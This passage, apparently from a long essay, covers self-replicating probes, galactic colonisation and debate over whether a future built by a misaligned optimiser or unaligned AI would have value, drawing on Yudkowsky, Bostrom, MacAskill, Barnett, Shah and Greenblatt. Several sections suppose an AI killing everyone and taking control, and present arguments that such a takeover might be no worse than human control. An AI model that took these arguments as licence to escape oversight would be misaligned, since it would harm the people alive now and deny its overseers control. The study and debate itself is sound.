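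The heat objection seems right about the 31-year figure, at least if the builders want the whole planet. It matters much less for how far the machines eventually spread, because even a delay of 100,000 years is short compared with the travel time to another galaxy.

### Launching the probes

Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a 30-gram replicator. They point out that the smallest acorns weigh about a gram and can grow into a large, solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. Because 30 grams may be too optimistic, they repeat the calculation for a 500-tonne replicator, based on a cautious design from 1980.

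Electromagnetic guns or lasers near the Sun would launch the probes, which would need to carry fuel only for slowing down. The fuel needed rises steeply with speed. A fusion rocket able to stop a 30-gram replicator travelling at 80% of the speed of light would weigh nearly 14 tonnes, most of it fuel. At 99%, it would weigh over a billion tonnes.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Probes per galaxy | Time to launch them all | Time with 500-tonne replicators |
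|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The times assume that the launchers get all of the swarm's power. The slowest probes could reach about 116 million galaxies and the fastest about 4 billion. Each probe that arrived would take a planet apart, build a swarm and launch probes to the stars of its new galaxy. Almost every star would then be only two or three generations of machines from the Sun.

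Armstrong and Sandberg admit that dust is one of the weakest points in the plan. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a trillionth of a kilogram hits as hard as a grenade. For one probe to survive on average, a launcher must send *e*^(*dAρ*) probes, where *d* is the distance, *A* the probe's cross-section and *ρ* the density of dangerous grains. They estimate that the farthest galaxies would need 31 probes each, which they round up to 40. With ten times as much dust, the exponent would rise from 3.4 to 34 and each galaxy would need about 700 trillion probes. Machines might then have to travel in shorter hops, more slowly or behind shields.

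### Whether probes would consume the galaxy

The idea of filling the galaxy with self-replicating probes is older than this plan. As Alex Ellery recounts in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), Michael Hart argued in 1975 that if advanced aliens existed, they would already be here, and Frank Tipler strengthened the argument in 1980 by adding self-replicating probes. A civilisation would have to build only the first few, and estimates of how long they would take to fill the galaxy range from 4 million to 300 million years, much less than the galaxy's age. Since we see no probes, Tipler concluded that no advanced aliens exist.

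Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that no wise civilisation would build such machines. They warned that a mutant line of probes might wipe out its makers, or keep multiplying until it had turned all the matter in the galaxy into probes (Wiley, 2011, *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*). Tipler had already accepted that mutation was a danger but thought engineers could deal with it. For example, a probe could compute a checksum, a number that changes if its instructions change, and not start any copy whose checksum was wrong.

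The dispute is largely about who would launch the probes. Sagan and Newman's argument works only if every civilisation holds back, and Ellery objects that no such explanation is likely to cover all civilisations at all times. Sagan and Newman's argument also applies only to launchers that would regret the loss of the galaxy, which a paperclip maximiser would not if the machinery ended up as paperclips.

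Martin Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, describes a scheme for exploring the whole galaxy without stripping it of resources. His probes travel at 1% of the speed of light in hops of up to 100 light years. At each stop, they spend about 1,000 years building a factory and launching the next generation. The frontier moves at ten-elevenths of the probes' speed and crosses the galaxy in about 10 million years, after about 1,000 generations.

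Each probe weighs about 10^10 kilograms with its fuel. A factory that launched 10,000 of them would use 10^14 kilograms, less than a ten-millionth of the mass of our asteroid belt, and most factories would launch far fewer. Barlow proposes sending mostly simpler probes that can't reproduce after the first million or so star systems, which would cut the number of self-replicating probes by a factor of about 1,000. He also suggests software limits on the number of probes per factory and the number of generations.

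Self-replicating probes need not consume the galaxy. They use only the resources their instructions specify, as long as those instructions survive copying.

### Copying errors and drifting goals

Suppose each copy has a probability *p* of an error that changes the probe's goal. The chance that a line of probes still has the original goal after 1,000 generations is (1 − *p*)^1000, which is about 37% if *p* is one in a thousand and 99.9% if *p* is one in a million.

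Barlow's scheme without the simpler probes involves about 4 × 10^11 copies, so even one error per million copies would leave about 400,000 probes with altered goals in the galaxy, not counting their descendants. For the expected number of such probes to be less than one, the error probability per copy, *p*, would have to be below about 2.5 × 10^−12.

Error correction could achieve this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the goal takes a billion bits to store and that each stored bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping in each generation. A probe with a single record would pick up about one error per generation. If it kept five records and took the majority value for each bit, an error would get through only when the same bit flipped in at least three of them. The probability of that is about 10 × (10^−9)^3 per bit, or 10^−17 for the whole goal. The expected number of altered goals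 among all 4 × 10^11 copies would then be about 4 × 10^−6. With three records, it would be about 1,200.

The calculation assumes that the records fail independently. A burst of radiation might damage all five at once, and a fault in the circuit that compares them could make the error correction fail. Software updates are another risk. Barlow would like to send them to his probes but notes that they would make the colonies more vulnerable to mutations and viruses. A probe that learns might also come to interpret an unchanged instruction differently. So over 1,000 generations a goal seems more likely to drift through bad design or deliberate changes than through random copying errors. Error correction would also preserve a goal that was wrong to begin with.

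Wiley has a different reason to think runaway probes are unlikely, based on a comparison with cancer. Filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion copies, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. He infers that the risk of a runaway probe should be about 100,000 times lower than one person's risk of cancer, even before engineers improve on biology. The comparison isn't very strong, because a probe is a different kind of machine from a cell and there is little reason to expect the same error rate. A runaway probe could also spread to other stars, whereas a cancer normally dies with its host.

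Mutants might also hunt other probes. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that such predators could stop probes from filling the galaxy. Wiley replies that they would rarely catch up, because the original probes move outward in all directions at full speed and predators, like the probes, have to stop to reproduce. A predator that arose east of the starting point could never catch the probes heading west before they reached the edge of the galaxy. But it could keep probes out of the region behind it, which Wiley calls a predator shadow. Enough predators on all sides could enclose the expansion, but that would require a high mutation rate. Even then, they would protect only the stars outside the enclosure, and inside it the predators would have replaced the original probes as the replicating machines.

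### Competition at the frontier

Goals could also change because some colonists spread faster than others. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) considers colonists who move from star to star, want different things, and act independently. Nobody can enforce property rights over empty star systems, so whoever arrives first gets them.

Suppose two kinds of colonist have ships that cover 10 light years in 20 years. The first kind spends 100 years building up each new colony, then sends out enough ships for 50 to survive. The second sends ships after only 20 years, with barely enough for one to survive. The first therefore advances 10 light years every 120 years, and the second does so every 40. After 12,000 years, the first has travelled 1,000 light years and the second 3,000. The first kind is far more numerous, but the second has already claimed every star the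 first reaches.

Hanson generalises this in terms of the distance *x* between one colony and the next, the time *T* between them, and the average number *G* of new colonies that each colony founds. Selection at the frontier favours behaviour that gives the highest speed *x*/*T* while keeping *G* at 1 or more. If *G* were well above 1, some colonists could leave earlier with fewer ships, pull ahead and become the new frontier. In the end, nearly all the growth at each star goes into replacing ships lost on the way. Colonists who spend resources on anything else, such as a good life for their members, fall behind.

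In Hanson's model, colonists who have fallen behind are mostly in a hurry to catch up, so they skip slow projects. He concludes that a region the wave has passed through could look almost empty and still contain large amounts of unused material.

Armstrong and Sandberg reply that Hanson's argument depends on short hops. Selection needs many generations, and their plan has only two or three. But if dust between galaxies makes long flights fail, machines would have to travel in short hops, and selection could act over thousands of generations.

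Colonists who care about other things could also imitate the fast ones, spreading as quickly as possible until no empty stars remained and only then building what they wanted. The instructions would add very little to a probe's weight, since Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a gram of diamond could hold more than all the data in the world. But every generation would have to keep to the plan. An optimiser that copied one goal accurately into all its probes could do this fairly easily, whereas human colonists with different aims would have to agree and keep agreeing. Hanson (2008) says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. The need to coordinate could be a real disadvantage for a human-made future, though agreeing on the rules for probes before launch would remove much of it.

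### Expanding civilisations that consume matter

Jay Olson's *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015) models the same race among many civilisations across the universe. Each one starts at a random place and time and expands outward as a sphere. Behind the leading probes, machines gather whatever matter they can use and turn it into energy, perhaps by feeding it to microscopic black holes. That energy ends up as waste radiation.

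In his main example, the probes travel at half the speed of light. The machines take 100 million years to get control of the matter in each region and then burn half of it every 10 billion years. They can collect only 2.5% of all matter, because most of it is dark matter. New expanding civilisations appear about once per billion years in a cube of space 4.6 billion light years on each side. Even at this low rate, they would already control about 88% of the universe. The earliest would end up with hundreds of times as much space as one that started now.

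Olson chose these numbers for convenience, and he calls his estimates of how much matter machines could burn and how fast "effectively pure guesses". The effect of speed is more reliable because it comes from geometry. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so a civilisation that expands ten times faster claims as much space as 1,000 slower ones, until they start to crowd each other. Slow expanders could therefore be very common and still end up with little of the space.

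### Where the launcher makes a difference

Olson mentions several reasons why a civilisation might expand, as well as the possibility that expansion starts by accident, when someone switches on a self-improving AI with a crude goal such as "maximize performance" and it has no reason to stop at the edge of its solar system. The same equations cover deliberate and accidental expansion, because the machines' purpose doesn't affect how fast they can dismantle Mercury to build solar collectors or what share of their probes dust destroys.

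The exception is a launcher who chooses to limit the spread. Barlow's probes would radio Earth every 100 years for permission to continue, and would stop building new probes if 1,000 years passed without approval. A radio order to stop would easily overtake a frontier that moves at less than 1% of the speed of light. But if one of Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes left at 99% of the speed of light, an order sent 1,000 years later would take about 99,000 years to catch it, so any limits would have to be built into the probe before launch.

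A civilisation that wants to leave most cosmic resources unused may also need to spread. Ellery argues in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) that self-replicating probes make sense for defence as well as exploration. Armstrong and Sandberg similarly suggest that a civilisation with no use for the universe might still send "police probes" everywhere, to stop rivals or its own breakaway groups from taking it. Those probes could leave nearly all matter untouched. An optimiser might send them too, but one that aimed to make as many paperclips as possible would have no reason to leave the matter untouched permanently.

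## The view that an optimiser's future would lose almost everything of value

Probes could carry much the same machinery whoever launched them, so the value of the future they create depends on what they build when they arrive. Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that any future not shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morals and "metamorals" will contain "almost nothing of worth". Metamorals are the standards people use when they revise their morals.

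### The fragility argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human values have many parts. People want there to be conscious beings who enjoy their lives, but they also want those lives to have variety, contact with reality, discovery and free choice.
2. Several of these parts are essential. A future that lacks one of them is worth almost nothing, however well it does on the others.
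3. A powerful optimiser sacrifices whatever its goal leaves out, if that helps it achieve the goal.
4. Intelligence alone does not supply the missing parts.
5. So a machine that has not inherited all the essential parts from humans will almost certainly make a future with almost no value.

Yudkowsky supports the second premise with three imaginary minds, each with nearly all human values. One lacks only boredom, so it replays a single, highly optimised experience for the rest of time. Another wants the feelings that humans enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The last makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. He says he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible. He thinks the loss of a single value would make the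 future almost worthless in more than one case, but not in every case.

Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he couldn't share and whose aims he couldn't understand, so he isn't defending human bodies or tastes. He expects such a future if things go well, but disagrees with people who expect it whoever is in charge. Wanting a universe with many kinds of mind is itself a human value, he says, one that only some humans hold and a paperclip maximiser lacks. In his argument, human choice therefore matters as a way to get a future that contains good things. If a machine with no human values happened to build the same civilisation, his argument would give no reason to consider it worse.

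The second premise is the easiest to reject. Hedonists think that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, so they consider consciousness and pleasure essential, but not variety or contact with reality. They might welcome a mind that replayed one superb experience forever. This weakens the argument against some optimisers, though not against a paperclip maximiser that creates no conscious beings.

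### What an optimiser does to a variable its goal omits

The third premise is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a machine controls 100 units of resources, which can go to pleasure (*x*) or variety (*y*). The true value is √(*xy*), so neither is worth anything without the other, and an even split is best. But the machine's goal includes only pleasure. Starting from an even split, it moves as many units as it can from variety to pleasure.

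| Units moved | Pleasure, which is also the machine's score | Variety | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 49 |
| 30 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 45 | 95 | 5 | 22 |
| 49 | 99 | 1 | 10 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A weak machine that could move only 10 units would raise its score by a fifth and reduce the true value by 2%. A powerful one would move all 50, and moving the last unit would raise its score by about 1% and destroy all the remaining value. Someone who tested the machine while it was weak might easily conclude that its goal was good enough.

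A goal can cause the same loss without omitting anything. Suppose the machine maximises 0.51*x* + 0.49*y*, where *x* is pleasure and *y* is variety. The weights are nearly equal, but every unit it moves from variety to pleasure raises its score slightly, so it moves them all. This happens because the goal makes pleasure a substitute for variety. If the machine instead maximised *x*^0.6 × *y*^0.4, it would choose 60 units of pleasure and 40 of variety, and lose only 2% of the true value. So a goal with somewhat wrong weights can still produce a good outcome, provided that it makes each thing essential.

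The example also depends on the assumption that pleasure and variety compete for the same resources. If variety used no resources, the machine would have no reason to remove it, and if variety helped to produce pleasure, the machine would keep some.

### Why useful curiosity might not last

Variety might well be useful, because a mind that never tries anything new can't find out what works best. Some people infer that any successful mind would dislike repetition. Yudkowsky replies that most optimisers would explore only as much as their goals required, then keep using the best option they had found.

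A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a mind wants the best experiences it can get, doesn't mind repetition, and has a billion years, or *T* = 3.7 × 10^11 days. Each day it can repeat its best experience so far, which has quality *b*, or try a new one, whose quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trial improves each later day by (1 − *b*)²/2 on average. Once *b* is close to 1, a trial also lowers that day's quality by about 0.5, because new experiences average 0.5. Trying something new is then worthwhile only while (1 − *b*)² × *T* is greater than 1. The search stops when the best experience is within 1/√*T* of perfect, which takes about √*T* trials, or 600,000 days (1,650 years). The mind would then repeat the same day for the rest of the billion years.

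The length of the search depends heavily on these assumptions. If quality had no upper limit and followed an exponential distribution, the search would take about 4% of the time instead. That would be over 40 million years of novelty, but repetition would still fill the other 96%.

Yudkowsky and Soares restate the case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement includes *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, which distinguishes the emotion of curiosity from its function. Any mind that wants to predict and steer the world has to investigate unfamiliar things. Humans do this partly because they feel curious, and they enjoy the feeling and are glad they enjoy it. A machine could instead estimate how useful some information would be and seek it out, without enjoying anything.

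*Resources for Chapter 5*, another part of the supplement, identifies two other points as central to the book's case. The first is that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so a superintelligence would have little use for them as workers or trading partners. The second is that it is unlikely to care about humans even a small amount. Slight concern could be enough for a machine that controlled a galaxy to keep everyone on Earth comfortable, since this would take only a tiny fraction of its resources. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a machine could feel joy or wonder, but they think its builders would have to design it carefully for that.

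This version relies less on the claim that one missing value ruins everything, since a machine that cared about nothing humans care about would lack all the essential values. It relies more on a prediction about what AI developers will build. The curiosity argument shows only that a mind could function without the emotion, and developers might still build one that has it.

### An economy with nobody to benefit

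*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how competition could produce a worthless future without a single powerful optimiser. In this scenario, some people become whole brain emulations, or uploads, and make many copies of themselves. Engineers learn to separate the parts of these minds and connect them in new ways. An upload can then rent a module that is better at arithmetic to do its accounts, and later rent others for language and even for decisions about its personal life. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves are less efficient, so over time the others outcompete them.

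Eventually there might be no complete minds left. The economy could be far richer and more intricate than today's and yet contain no being whose welfare matters. Bostrom calls this "an uninhabited society". He thinks it would be a catastrophe because none of the machines would be conscious, so nobody would benefit from the wealth. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, because he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

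In a second scenario the workers are conscious but do only repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Humour, friendship, art and play would have disappeared because they no longer helped anyone compete. This challenges the hope that competition between AIs would keep them lively and curious, since competition might reward curiosity but might also remove any trait that gives no advantage.

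Bostrom argues that we have no strong reason to think either scenario won't happen, though he doesn't claim that either will. He thinks life's past progress is poor evidence against them. Even if life died out on 99.9% of planets before intelligent beings evolved, all such beings would live on the other 0.1% and, like us, would look back on an unbroken record of success.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to the corporations we create as to children. In a passage quoted in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he suggests that thinking of AIs as children leads many people to feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, and not to believe that an AI would have a goal as dull as making paperclips. The children might spread through the universe making their own strange kind of art, but an automated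 PepsiCo might spread just as far in pursuit of profit, or of something that had once stood for profit.

Bostrom points out that although corporations are very complex and contain people, we generally assume that they are not conscious and value them only for what they do for people. If a company's staff, customers and owners were all unconscious machines, it could keep growing without doing anyone any good.

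Christiano didn't think that either comparison was accurate. He thought that some unaligned AIs might be good successors to humanity, and that people should find out which before handing over control. His example therefore doesn't show that an AI's future would be worthless, only that a hopeful analogy isn't evidence that it would be good. (Matthew Barnett argues that an AI trained on human data would share many human concepts, which would make it less alien than a paperclip maximiser.)

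### Whether human values were a lucky accident

Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky's conclusion. In a comment on the 2009 post, he asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values when it could have produced others. If nearly all possible values lead to worthless futures, it looks like a remarkable coincidence that evolution gave us some of the few that don't.

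Yudkowsky answered that people judge evolution's path by the values it gave them, so of course they think it turned out well. A paperclip maximiser could be equally impressed that a programming error had led it to love paperclips.

This removes the coincidence, but it also makes clear that "worthless" in the argument means worthless by human standards. A paperclip universe would not be worthless by the standards of the machine that made it. Many people will be content with that, since they have no other standards to use. It is less satisfactory for moral realists, who think that some things are valuable whatever anyone believes, because they still have to explain why evolution led humans towards the true values. If the explanation is that intelligent beings can discover those values by reasoning, machines might discover them too, although under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis they might not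 act on them.

Yudkowsky is more optimistic about aliens than about badly designed machines. In the same discussion, he rated an evolved alien species highly likely to have something like pleasure and pain, moderately likely to have a human kind of boredom, and unlikely to have a sense of humour. For a paperclip maximiser, he rated pleasure and pain moderately likely and the other two unlikely. He thought that pleasure and pain are a simple way for evolution to guide behaviour, and that boredom may grow out of how nervous systems get used to things. So a universe settled by aliens could contain much of what he cares about despite inheriting nothing from humans, which is in tension with his original claim about any future without that inheritance.

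### Whether humans would miss the target too

If good futures are this rare, human control may not be enough to reach one. MacAskill develops this worry in his essay series *Better Futures* (2025), most fully in "No Easy Eutopia", which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse. A eutopia is a future at least 90% as good as the best one humanity could feasibly reach.

To make "90% as good" precise, they give human extinction a value of 0, provided no morally valuable successor replaces us, and the best feasible future a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two. They then imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live in peace and are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little.

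Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even this future could lose most of the value available. It might be far too small, because a galaxy of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times as much as a single solar system. People might own digital minds and treat them as tools. Or they might give digital minds full voting rights and soon be outnumbered by them, which would be a disaster if human values are specially important. People might also be wrong about what makes a life go well. If only pleasure matters, a civilisation devoted to art and achievement wastes resources that could have supported far more pleasure. But a universe of blissful machines without knowledge or friendship would lose nearly all the value it could have had if those things matter too.

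They suggest treating the value of the future as the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. For example, a future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors has an average score of 0.78 but a value of only 0.021. Without the factor of 0.03, its value would be about 0.71. If there are five factors and each is equally likely to take any value in that range, the average future is worth about 0.03, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures would be at least half as good as the one at the 99.9th percentile.

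This applies the fragility argument to futures that humans control. MacAskill uses it to question how much effort should go into preventing catastrophes, in which he includes takeover by misaligned AI. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the futures that follow are on average a tenth as good as the best. Removing all the risk would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02, to the expected value of the future. Making every surviving future ideal would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which is 36 times as much.

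None of this makes the optimiser's future better. A human-made future worth a tenth of the best is still worth far more than one worth nothing, and a tenth could be wonderful. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining low-scoring futures as barren, since our own world with all the harm removed might also score very low. The ranking would reverse only if human-made futures were on average worse than nothing. That might happen if they contained enormous suffering, or on some views of population ethics that count a life in favour of the future only if its total wellbeing exceeds some threshold. On those views, even a future full of happy but very short-lived beings could be worse than an empty one.

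Some humans are also trying to reach a good future, an advantage that the product model leaves out. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a narrow target as one where few futures would be mostly great if people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. They conclude that a society would have to aim at the target deliberately to hit it. Humans start with some concern for all the values on Yudkowsky's list, and can argue about the rest. A paperclip maximiser aims at something else, and by default will keep doing so.

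Humans can also correct their mistakes. In a five-factor model, a future that scores 0.5 on every factor is worth about 0.03, and each factor people raise to 1 doubles the total. An optimiser's future with one factor fixed at zero stays at zero whatever happens to the others. MacAskill therefore recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes without having to know yet what they are.

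There is some historical support for this reply. For most of the time since farming began, people lived with slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishments, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. Later generations came to see them as wrong, and abolished or reduced many of them. But this took thousands of years, and modern farming now makes tens of billions of animals suffer every year. Correction also depends on somebody noticing the mistake, and future people might not notice. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that they could engineer their own preferences to be satisfied with a future far short of what was possible.

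The ability to correct course is also a reason to keep control now. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, makes this argument in a comment on Carlsmith's (2024) essay *Being nicer than Clippy*. Suppose our descendants study moral philosophy for millions of years and work out what is right, but by then control only a small part of the universe because they gave the rest to AIs with different values. Dai thinks it would be better to keep the resources and hand some over later if that turns out to be right.

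Carlsmith, a philosopher, agrees that this matters but replies that it would also justify much narrower control. The programmers of the first superintelligence could use the same reasoning to give power only to themselves, and promise to share it if they decided on reflection that they should. Dai answers that other people would have good reason not to trust them, and that small groups have a poor record of solving moral questions. These are good reasons to include many people, and they might also favour a compromise with AIs that have other values. But they make human control harder to defend simply as a way of keeping options open.

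People may also have little time to correct the probes, because new instructions might not catch up with the fastest ones until they had taken many planets apart. People could avoid this by waiting to launch, or by sending only police probes at first. Waiting would be risky if rivals were also preparing to launch.

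## The view that what a future contains matters and who made it does not

Yudkowsky and Bostrom judge a future by what it contains, and they object to an optimiser-made future because they expect it to contain almost nothing good. Some writers who apply the same test think an AI civilisation might be about as good as a human one, and others think it would be far better.

### The impartial argument

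Total utilitarianism is the simplest form of this view. It values a future at *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ, where each *w* is the lifetime welfare of one of the *n* beings who ever live in it. Welfare might consist of pleasant experiences, as hedonists think, or of getting what one wants, as preference utilitarians think. Either way, the sum has no term for a being's species, what its mind runs on, or who decided that it should exist. A future with a trillion humans is therefore as good as one with a trillion AIs if their lives are equally good.

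Who makes a future can still affect how good it is, since humans and machines might fill it with different things. But anyone who defends human control on these grounds has to show that it would lead to more welfare.

The argument also implies that the loss from human extinction depends on what replaces us. Suppose the human-made future has a value of 1 and an empty universe has a value of 0. If an asteroid kills everyone and nothing replaces us, the loss is 1. If AIs kill everyone and then build a civilisation worth *v*, the loss is 1 − *v*, which is small if *v* is close to 1 and negative if *v* is greater than 1. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and its economics, argued in 2024 that people who worry about the long-run future often confuse these two kinds of extinction.

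### Barnett's case that unaligned AI might be no worse

Barnett uses "unaligned" to describe AIs that don't share the preferences of their makers or users. Employees don't share all of their employer's preferences either, which is why they want wages, but they mostly behave well and fit into society. He expects unaligned AIs to be similar, because companies would keep training their products to get along with people even if every alignment researcher quit. So he is comparing the human-made future with something like a rich AI civilisation, rather than with a barren universe of paperclips.

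He argues that such AIs would probably be conscious. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, and their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in such different nervous systems, it is unlikely to be a rare accident. Most theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a machine could process information in the same way.

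A conscious AI might have a good life even if its goal seemed pointless to us. Barnett imagines a civilisation of paperclip makers who enjoy making paperclips. He thinks an AI's desire for a paperclip is no less worthy than a person's desire for a luxury watch, because in both cases what counts morally is the satisfaction of the one who gets it.

Barnett also doubts that an AI's goals would be so alien. AIs learn largely from human text, which is full of human ideas about what is worth having. An AI could understand those ideas without caring about them, but he sees little reason to expect its values to be as arbitrary as wanting to make paperclips.

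He also argues that we should expect less of humans. Few people are total utilitarians, and many have preferences that conflict with it. For example, most people want to keep wild land wild, although data centres built on it might support huge numbers of happy digital minds. Most also eat meat, even if they dislike what it does to animals.

In an earlier essay, he predicted that people with aligned AIs would use them mainly to increase their own consumption. Gifts and charity made up only 3.1% of household spending in the United States in 2019. People might settle other star systems for profit and give little thought to filling them with happy beings. If the capacity to suffer made AI workers more productive, people might create suffering on a vast scale, as they already do in farming.

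Barnett concludes that, for a total utilitarian, the value of aligning AI is very uncertain and perhaps close to neutral. In the discussion that followed, he gave a probability of over 30%, and perhaps over 40%, that alignment work does harm by this standard.

### Whether the machines would feel anything

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was less confident that AIs would feel pleasure and pain. Evolution had to put learning and thinking in the same brain, where pain may teach an animal what to avoid. Developers can separate the two, because they improve an AI by adjusting its internal numbers from outside, guided by a score that the AI does not receive as an input when it thinks. An AI might therefore have no use for pain. Shah gave this kind of explanation a probability of about 20%, but stressed that he had made the number up.

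Barnett replied that uncertainty about AI consciousness doesn't settle which future is better. Suppose AIs have a 70% chance of being conscious and humans are certain to be. If the two futures are otherwise alike, the AI future has 70% of the human one's expected value. The two values would be equal if AIs, when conscious, produced about 1.43 times as much welfare as humans from the same resources, and Barnett thinks efficient design might achieve this. But the calculation assumes the AIs' welfare would be positive. Another participant in the discussion worried that AIs would spend far more time producing things than enjoying them, and that fear and stress might be useful to a mind at work.

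The same participant explained why Barnett's octopus example fails to persuade many people. These people think of intelligence as the ability to steer towards a goal, and of joy, friendship and consciousness as things a mind might or might not care about. On that view, evolution could have produced consciousness many times without consciousness being part of that ability. Barnett's argument is stronger if capable thinking of any kind comes with consciousness, but nobody has established that it does.

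### Whether humans would use the resources better

Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, thought Barnett was paying too much attention to ordinary economic activity. He argued that someone who set out to create good lives could get far more welfare from the same computers than an economy would produce by accident. Suppose a civilisation devotes a share *s* of its resources to creating good lives, which yields *D* units of welfare per unit of resources, and uses the rest for other things, which yield *d* units. The average yield is then *sD* + (1 − *s*)*d*.

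If, for illustration, *d* is 1 and *D* is 1,000, a civilisation that devotes 3% of its resources to creating good lives produces an average value of about 31 per unit of resources, while one that devotes 0.1% produces about 2. If *D* were only 2, the averages would be 1.03 and 1.001, and the difference would hardly matter. So if Greenblatt is right about *D*, the better future is the one whose rulers devote more resources to creating welfare on purpose. He expects humans to do this because he thinks that many of them would reach similar moral views if they reflected carefully for a very long time with greatly improved minds.

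Barnett accepts neither point. He argues that an AI that used its resources to give itself intense pleasure would create just as much welfare as one that gave the same pleasure to others, so selfish spending could also produce a lot of welfare. He also doubts that reflection would lead people to agree, since they could reflect in many different ways. Barnett asks why Greenblatt wouldn't leave the thinking to AIs if he is willing to leave it to future humans whose conclusions he can't foresee.

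Another reader pointed out a weakness in the argument about consumption. Once people are much richer, they may easily satisfy their selfish wants and might then devote most of the resources to moral aims. Barnett answered that people today are far richer than their ancestors but don't obviously give a larger share to charity. That is a fair point about the past few centuries, but it may not apply to resources on this scale. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, or about 12 for each person alive. Unless people compete for status by owning stars, it is hard to see how they could use so much on themselves.

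Shah's main objection does not depend on any assumption about reflection. Imagine a million possible sets of values, all compatible with human moral ideas. Humanity holds 1,000 of them, including yours, and gives each an equal share of the future, so yours get 1/1,000. An unaligned AI picks *S* of the million sets at random and also gives each an equal share. The chance that yours are among them is *S*/1,000,000, and if they are, they get 1/*S* of the future, so their expected share is 1/1,000,000 whatever *S* is. Since some humans are total utilitarians, a total utilitarian should expect their values to get a larger share of the future under humans.

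Barnett objected that the next generation of humans will also have new values. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago, so it might not last another 500. He argued that people who don't fear their grandchildren for this reason should fear AIs less. He also thought utilitarianism was less of an accident than the model implied, because the wish to create many good experiences is simple and conscious AIs might arrive at it by themselves. Shah answered that humans share far more background with their descendants than with AIs. He thought simplicity couldn't explain why some people are utilitarians, because feeling pleasure and pain and having empathy for others probably play a large part, and AIs might lack them.

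Shah has the stronger argument about the direction of the difference. We know that some humans want a universe full of good lives, but we know only that AIs might. This gives a total utilitarian some reason to prefer human control, even if most humans want other things.

The two sides are closer on the size of the difference than they appear. Greenblatt guessed that control by other humans would reduce the value of the future, by his own standards, by a factor of 5 to 20, and that control by unaligned AIs would reduce it by a factor of 20 to 100. On those figures, a human-made future is worth between one and 20 times as much as an AI-made one. A factor of 20 is large, but Yudkowsky claims a much larger difference, since he holds that the AI future would be worth almost nothing.

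Part of the dispute was also about which AIs they meant. When Barnett said that unaligned AIs would face strong pressure to be kind and helpful, Shah replied that this sounded like a world in which alignment had gone quite well.

### The people alive now

Barnett nevertheless wants developers to align AI, for the sake of people who already exist. Aligned AIs would try to keep them alive, and could make them much richer and healthier. In his view, an AI that killed everyone would do wrong mainly by causing billions of deaths, even if it then built a civilisation as good as ours. This gives people today a reason to prefer the human-made future, but it does not make that future better from an impartial point of view.

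The same concern makes Barnett sceptical of long delays. Suppose that postponing a cure for ageing by 100 years would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. That would save an expected 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today, but nearly all 8 billion would die of old age before the cure arrived. Barnett rejects this trade, though someone who valued the survival of the species for its own sake might accept it. He regards valuing the species in that way as speciesist.

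Barnett cited a model by the economist Chad Jones of how much extinction risk people might accept for the wealth AI could bring. If people's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their income, they might accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster than that, they would accept much less risk. They might accept more if AI also lengthened their lives, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra income does. Barnett inferred that a delay would probably be bad for people alive today if the chance of extinction was below one in three. A short pause that made AI much safer could still be worth it to them, but he doubted that a pause would have that effect.

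### What tests of AI preferences have found

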